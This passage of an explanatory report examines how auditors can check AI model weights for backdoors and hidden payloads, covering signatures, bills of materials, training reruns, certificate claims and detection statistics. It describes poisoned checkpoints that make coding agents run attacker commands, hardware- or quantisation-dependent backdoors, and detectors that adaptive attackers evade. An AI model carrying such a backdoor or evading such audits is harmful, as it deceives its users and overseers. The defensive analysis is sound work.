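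Pressure for more testing is growing. In a joint report with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is a reason to want better tests, not evidence that a particular model has a backdoor. The US National Security Agency and its partners have also warned organisations about hidden backdoors and malware in models, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

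Britain relies on a voluntary code, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which gives data poisoning and "model obfuscation" among the reasons AI needs its own security rules. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), developers should, for example, give confidential training data and weights proportionate protection and keep their development environments separate. These measures make a model harder to tamper with, but they don't include searching it for content that is already there.

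The official *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, gives examples of how to meet the code's provisions but no fixed set of tests to pass. The code has since become the basis for a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Wired-Gov reports that the standard covers data poisoning and model manipulation, and that Britain will update its code to match.

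### Signatures

Inspecting the weights can't settle every question, so an auditor can also check where they came from. The simplest evidence is a digital signature. The publisher computes a hash of the checkpoint and signs it with a private key. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and check the signature with the publisher's public key. If the check succeeds, the file is identical, bit for bit, to the one the key's owner signed.

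A hash posted next to the file is weaker evidence than a signature, because someone who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. A signature also protects against impostors. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found could not have carried a valid signature from OpenAI unless the attackers had stolen its key. But this would have protected only users who knew that OpenAI signed its models and checked for the signature.

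A signature proves where a weight file came from and that it has not been altered since it was signed. The signature will still be valid if the publisher or an employee planted a backdoor before the file was signed.

Sanitisation also invalidates the publisher's signature, because overwriting the low bits or reordering the weights changes the file's hash. Fine-tuning or quantising the model has the same effect. A careful company would check the signature first, sanitise the model, and then sign the new file itself with a note of what it had changed.

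### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a model, including the parent model, the datasets, any adapters and the software, ideally with a hash for each. If someone later finds a backdoor in the parent, the owners of models derived from it can learn that their models may be affected.

Without such a list, they may not know. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Cisco research described in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) found that a country-of-origin label can hide the other models a model depends on.

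The supplier's list of the parent model and training datasets is unverified, but an auditor can check parts of it against the weights. A fine-tuned model's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to an unrelated model's, so a false claim about the parent might be easy to expose. A dataset missing from the list would be much harder to notice, because a few hundred poisoned examples leave no explicit record in the weights.

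### Repeating the training

A full training record contains the data in the order it was used, the settings, software, random numbers and intermediate checkpoints. An auditor with this record can repeat the training and compare the result with the supplier's model. A match would rule out secret edits to the finished weights, including the small edits to neurons that Microsoft demonstrated.

Repeating the training wouldn't rule out a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned data, because the second model would learn it too. The auditor could at least search the data, which helped the successful teams in the blind audit of 2025. The auditor would also need to check the random numbers used in training. NIST cites an attack in which someone who controls them can make a model less accurate on chosen classes.

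Few suppliers could offer this much evidence. According to NIST, few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details of their data sources, and often no single organisation controls all the data. Many datasets are lists of links to files on other people's servers, and an attacker can buy an abandoned web address and replace the files there. Published hashes let a developer check that the files haven't changed since the list was compiled.

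Repeating the whole training of a large model would also cost about as much as training it did. A cheaper option is to check a sample. The supplier first publishes hashes of all the intermediate checkpoints, so that it can't alter them later. The auditor then picks some of the stretches between checkpoints at random and repeats only those. Suppose that there are 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 20. If the supplier tampered with 100 of them, the chance of picking at least one is

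1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If the supplier tampered with only one, the chance of detecting it is 2%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing a supplier whose records are largely false, but it would probably miss one brief intervention.

Even an honest rerun of the training may not reproduce the weights exactly. NIST notes that randomness and other unpredictable behaviour make training hard to verify. Recording the random numbers removes one cause, but chips that work in parallel can still introduce rounding differences. The auditor then has to accept small differences, which could conceal data hidden in the lowest bits of the weights. Sanitising the finished model would remove that data.

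### Five claims

An auditor's certificate is useful only if readers know exactly what the auditor is claiming. The table lists five statements that a customer or regulator might want, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | What can support it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches the publisher's | A matching hash and a valid signature | The publisher may have planted something, or lost control of its key |
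| The file runs no code on loading | A data-only format such as safetensors, and a check that the file follows its rules | Other files in the repository may contain code, and the model may cause harm once it is running |
| Known storage methods have been neutralised | Sanitisation, tested on planted payloads in the same kind of model | Weights that the tool skips, and payloads designed to survive it |
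| No known backdoor type was found | Named tests with measured error rates on similar models | Unfamiliar backdoors, and attackers who know the tests |
| No backdoor exists | Nothing available for a large language model | The whole claim |

An auditor can sign the first two with some confidence, because they concern the file and not what the network has learned. The words "on loading" matter, though, because a model can also cause harm after it is loaded. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft's Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. This could happen even with a valid safetensors file if the agent has permission to run commands.

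The third claim is about removal, so an auditor can sign it without knowing whether the model ever contained a payload. The certificate should name the methods so that another expert can check it, as in "Low-bit payloads have been overwritten in every tensor." An expert could not check the claim "The model contains no hidden data", which would also be false for a classifier that had memorised its training pictures and could reproduce them when run backwards.

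The fourth claim depends most on the details. A certificate should give the exact file, the tests and their versions, the thresholds, and the results on known clean and backdoored models. It should also state the number format, because a model can seem harmless at full precision and become harmful after quantisation, according to research cited by NIST. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because this seemed to be the version Z.ai runs for its own users. Someone who downloads the 16-bit version can't assume every result still holds.

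In CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration from November, a model responded to a greeting on a Mac by opening the calculator. On an NVIDIA A100, it only replied politely to the same greeting, although the weight files had matching hashes. Auditors should therefore run a model on the kind of hardware its users will have.

No auditor could honestly sign the fifth claim for a current language model. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. For other networks, formal verification is not yet practical. Engineers use it to prove mathematically that aircraft and cryptographic software meets a specification, but NIST describes it as very expensive and not yet able to handle today's large models. It would also require a specification of what the model must never do for every possible input, and nobody has one for a chatbot.

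### The value of a positive result

Suppose that a public site has a million models, of which 100 contain a backdoor. A test detects 99% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, which would be excellent by current standards. It flags

0.99 × 100 = 99 backdoored models

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 clean models

so only 99 of the 10,098 flagged models, or about 1%, have a backdoor. If an expert needed an hour to investigate each one, the list would take more than five years of working time.

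The same test is far more useful on a group of models in which backdoors are more common. If p is the share of bad models in the group, the share among those flagged is

0.99 × p / (0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

| Bad models in the group | Bad models among those flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

A regulator who already has reason to suspect a supplier can therefore learn much more from a positive result than a site that scans everything can. But nobody knows p for any real group of models.

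A second test could shorten the list. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 98 backdoored models and 100 clean ones would fail both tests, so roughly half of the remaining suspects would be backdoored. But two tests often misclassify the same models. For example, an unusual learning rate, which caused errors in Khilar's method, might also cause errors in another test that measures weight differences.

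A negative result is easier to misread. In this example, 989,902 models pass and only one has a backdoor. A model that passes is therefore very likely to be clean, but 99.99% of the models were clean before testing. If the 99% detection rate is right, passing the test lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 990,000.

### Three hundred trials without a miss

That detection rate has to come from experiments. Suppose that an auditor plants payloads in 300 models and the test finds all of them. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this perfect score is

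(1 − m)^300

which is about 5% when m is 1%. With 95% confidence, then, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that a test misses fewer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

Few detectors have been tested on even 300 models. Such small tests also limit what we can conclude about false positives. A detector that raised no false alarms on 300 clean models could still raise 10,000 on a site with a million models.

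The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred copies of one model with the same malware in the same place are closer to one trial than to 300. If the auditor instead used three hiding methods in 100 models each, the limit for each method would be about 3%.

The experiment gives no limit for a fourth method, because the 1% figure applies only to payloads like those tested and an attacker can choose a different one. An attacker who has the detector can also adapt to it by changing a model until it passes, then uploading it.

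NIST recommends that researchers try to break the defences they propose, and notes that many defences look strong until someone tries an attack the designers hadn't foreseen. When Khilar tried to break a defence that had succeeded on every backdoored model in the main test, it failed against an attacker who knew the method. A certificate that reported only the main test result would be accurate but badly misleading.

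### Deterrence and false confidence

Audits can help because many attackers are careless. Several of the malicious uploads to Hugging Face reused the same reverse shell. People who copy code like this would probably also copy a published hiding method, and a standard audit could detect or destroy what they hid. An attacker who doesn't know which tests an inspector will run has to prepare for all of them, which takes time and skill.

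Audits may also deter people inside a company. An employee who knows that the company sanitises every exported model has less reason to hide patients' scans in the low bits of the weights. Signatures and training records add to the deterrent by making it easier to find out who changed a model and when.

Weight audits could plausibly deter attackers, but nobody has measured how many give up because of one. Some would instead choose an easier route, such as a malicious script distributed with the model.

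The case against audits is that people will read "no known backdoor type was found" as "safe". A company might then let a model run commands or read customer records when it would otherwise have been more careful, so an audit could raise the total risk even though it removed some bad models. The backdoored models that passed would also tend to come from the most capable attackers, since careless attackers' models would have failed the audit.

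Public labels make this worse because they rarely have room for the details. A green tick on a download page leaves out that the detector worked on adapters for small models and that nobody has tried it on a model with trillions of weights. A company that buys an audit also has an incentive to prefer the shortest and most reassuring wording.

The argument that audits deter misuse is stronger for stored data, because sanitisation can work without detecting the data. False confidence is the greater danger with backdoors in large language models, which are hard to detect and remove. A regulator that requires audits should make sanitisation routine and treat a negative backdoor test as weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

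Better evidence would have to come from people who aren't trying to sell a detector. *AI Integrity*, from the policy research group IAPS, describes current defences against backdoors and secret loyalties as "significantly underdeveloped" and doubts that the market alone will pay for the work. It recommends exercises in which private security companies try to poison the most advanced models while teams from the intelligence agencies test the security of the systems around them. If separate teams then tried to find what the companies had planted, the exercises could measure how often audits miss the work of skilled attackers, as TrojAI did for smaller models.

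Until those figures exist, an audit is safest as one precaution among several. A company can also run a coding agent on an isolated machine, keep passwords away from the agent and have someone review its code before release. An attacker would then gain much less from a backdoor that the audit missed.
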